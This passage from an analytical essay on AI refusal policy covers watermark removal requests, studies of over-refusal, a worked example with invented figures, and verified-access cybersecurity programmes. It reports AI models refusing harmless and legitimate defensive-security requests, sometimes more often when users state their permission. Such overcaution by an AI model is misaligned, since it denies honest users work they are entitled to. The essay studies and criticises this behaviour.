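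Refusing more often doesn't reliably make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them small and fairly old. They found almost no relationship between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.032). Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless requests in one test but complied with 11.7 per cent of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were both below 1 per cent. So a developer may be able to reduce mistaken refusals without accepting more harm, by training a model to distinguish better between harmless and harmful requests.

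Many of these mistakes seem to come from the wording of requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models could refuse a routine task over an alarming keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. With watermarks, a model would make the equivalent mistake if it refused a researcher who used the word "watermark" and helped a thief who asked it to tidy up a picture.

Stating an honest purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. They refused 21.8 per cent when students mentioned that they had permission or were on the defending team, and 11.6 per cent when students didn't. Students may have explained themselves more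 when the task looked suspicious, so the researchers rewrote the same requests without the explanation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may treat explanations better, but its findings are a serious problem for the context rule. A photographer who writes "I own this picture" gives the assistant the information it needs, yet a model trained on many such claims that were false might become more suspicious. Asking a question is only useful if a plausible answer makes the model more willing to help.

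### How many refusals it takes to prevent one harm

This example uses invented figures to show what these error rates mean for a refusal policy. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests to remove marks, of which 300 are harmful. It refuses 90 per cent of the harmful requests (270) and 40 per cent of the other 700 (280). The 40 per cent rate lies between the average in *RefusalBench* and the result for GPT-5.5.

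Wrongdoers who are refused can still try a photo editor or a removal website. If 80 per cent of the 270 succeed elsewhere, the refusals prevent 54 harms. The assistant also turns away 280 honest users, about five for each harm prevented.

Nobody knows whether 80 per cent is anywhere near right, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Refused wrongdoers who succeed elsewhere | Harms prevented | Honest users refused per harm prevented |
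|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.7 | 104 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 21 |
| 80% | 54 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 135 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 216 | 1.3 |

These ratios don't settle the matter, because a harm and a refusal are rarely equally bad. If a refusal delays an honest user by two minutes, five refusals waste about ten minutes, which may be justified to protect a photographer's fee. The five refusals probably aren't justified if one of the users is a blind student who can't read a handout the night before an exam. Preventing a convincing fake of a politician might justify a hundred mistaken refusals, but the person who made it is also more determined than most, so the 99 per cent row may be the right one.

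Honest users can also turn to other tools. If 80 per cent of the 280 find one, 224 lose some time and only 56 go without the help they wanted. Other tools make refusal less useful against the thief, but also less harmful to the photographer. The usual argument that refusal is futile leaves out the second effect.

The share of harmful requests matters just as much. Suppose only 30 of the 1,000 are harmful and everything else, including the 80 per cent, stays the same. The assistant now refuses 27 wrongdoers and 388 honest users and prevents 5.4 harms, so it turns away 72 honest users for each harm prevented. Requests to clean up agency previews may well resemble the first example, and requests for image resizers may resemble the second or a more extreme case. This is a good reason not to treat every request that mentions a mark with the same suspicion.

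An average can also make a strict rule look better than it is. Under a narrower rule, the assistant might refuse 60 per cent of the 300 harmful requests and only 5 per cent of the 700 others. If 80 per cent of the refused wrongdoers succeed elsewhere, this rule prevents 36 harms and turns away 35 honest users. The original rule prevents 18 more harms but turns away 245 more honest users, nearly 14 for each additional harm prevented. A developer choosing between the two rules should use this figure of nearly 14 rather than the original rule's average of five.

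### Verified access in cybersecurity

Verified access is meant to reduce the number of honest people a strict rule turns away. Companies can test it in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen some safeguards there for people they have verified.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply if they have a paid plan and a government photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs at least two certified testers, a business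 registration at least a year old, and recent evidence of its work. These reviews should take two weeks but are running late. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels, and individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key that meets its requirements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that they must pass a government ID check. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Approval for Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. An organisation needs Daybreak Red for that.

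Both companies limit the work to systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI doesn't let members use Daybreak to serve customers, though it has a separate programme for partners. Anthropic allows some work for customers, but users must apply again to do it. It normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it bans at every level any request with a stated malicious purpose. Both companies warn that approved users may still get some refusals.

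Neither programme covers watermarks. Anthropic states that membership changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so a researcher approved to analyse malware gets no extra help testing an image's invisible watermark.

Applicants have little recourse if a company gets the decision wrong. Anthropic lets them apply again after only seven days. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and under its *Service Specific Terms* it has to give notice of such changes only if the programme's own terms require it. At OpenAI, support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that they had passed the ID check but were still rejected, with no way to take the matter further. Anthropic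 had verified the same person instantly. That's one person's account, but OpenAI has also apologised for an error in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' access. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting it back.

In this respect the programmes are worse than the exemption process under section 1201, because a rejected Daybreak applicant may never learn the reason. The Librarian's process takes far longer, but the Copyright Office publishes its reasons at length, opponents and supporters can read each other's evidence, and courts have been able to review the result since 2024.

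Some honest applicants will fail for reasons unrelated to their honesty. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October 2026, the company considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are reasonable for hacking tools, but applied to watermarks they could exclude a human-rights group in a repressive country that wants to know whether the marks on its own footage will survive.

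A programme for watermark researchers would also need a different rule about who gives permission. In cybersecurity, a system's owner has to agree to a test, which makes sense because the test can damage the system. A watermark test damages only copies of files, so the files' owner should give permission, not the company that designed the watermark.

The programme could be small, limited to people who want to build a remover that works on other people's files. Researchers shouldn't need to join it to measure an open-source watermark on their own pictures or to get help understanding a published attack. Applicants without a university post could qualify with a published paper or a record of useful code. The developer should give rejected applicants a reason and let someone outside the company review the decision, particularly when the watermark being tested is the developer's own.
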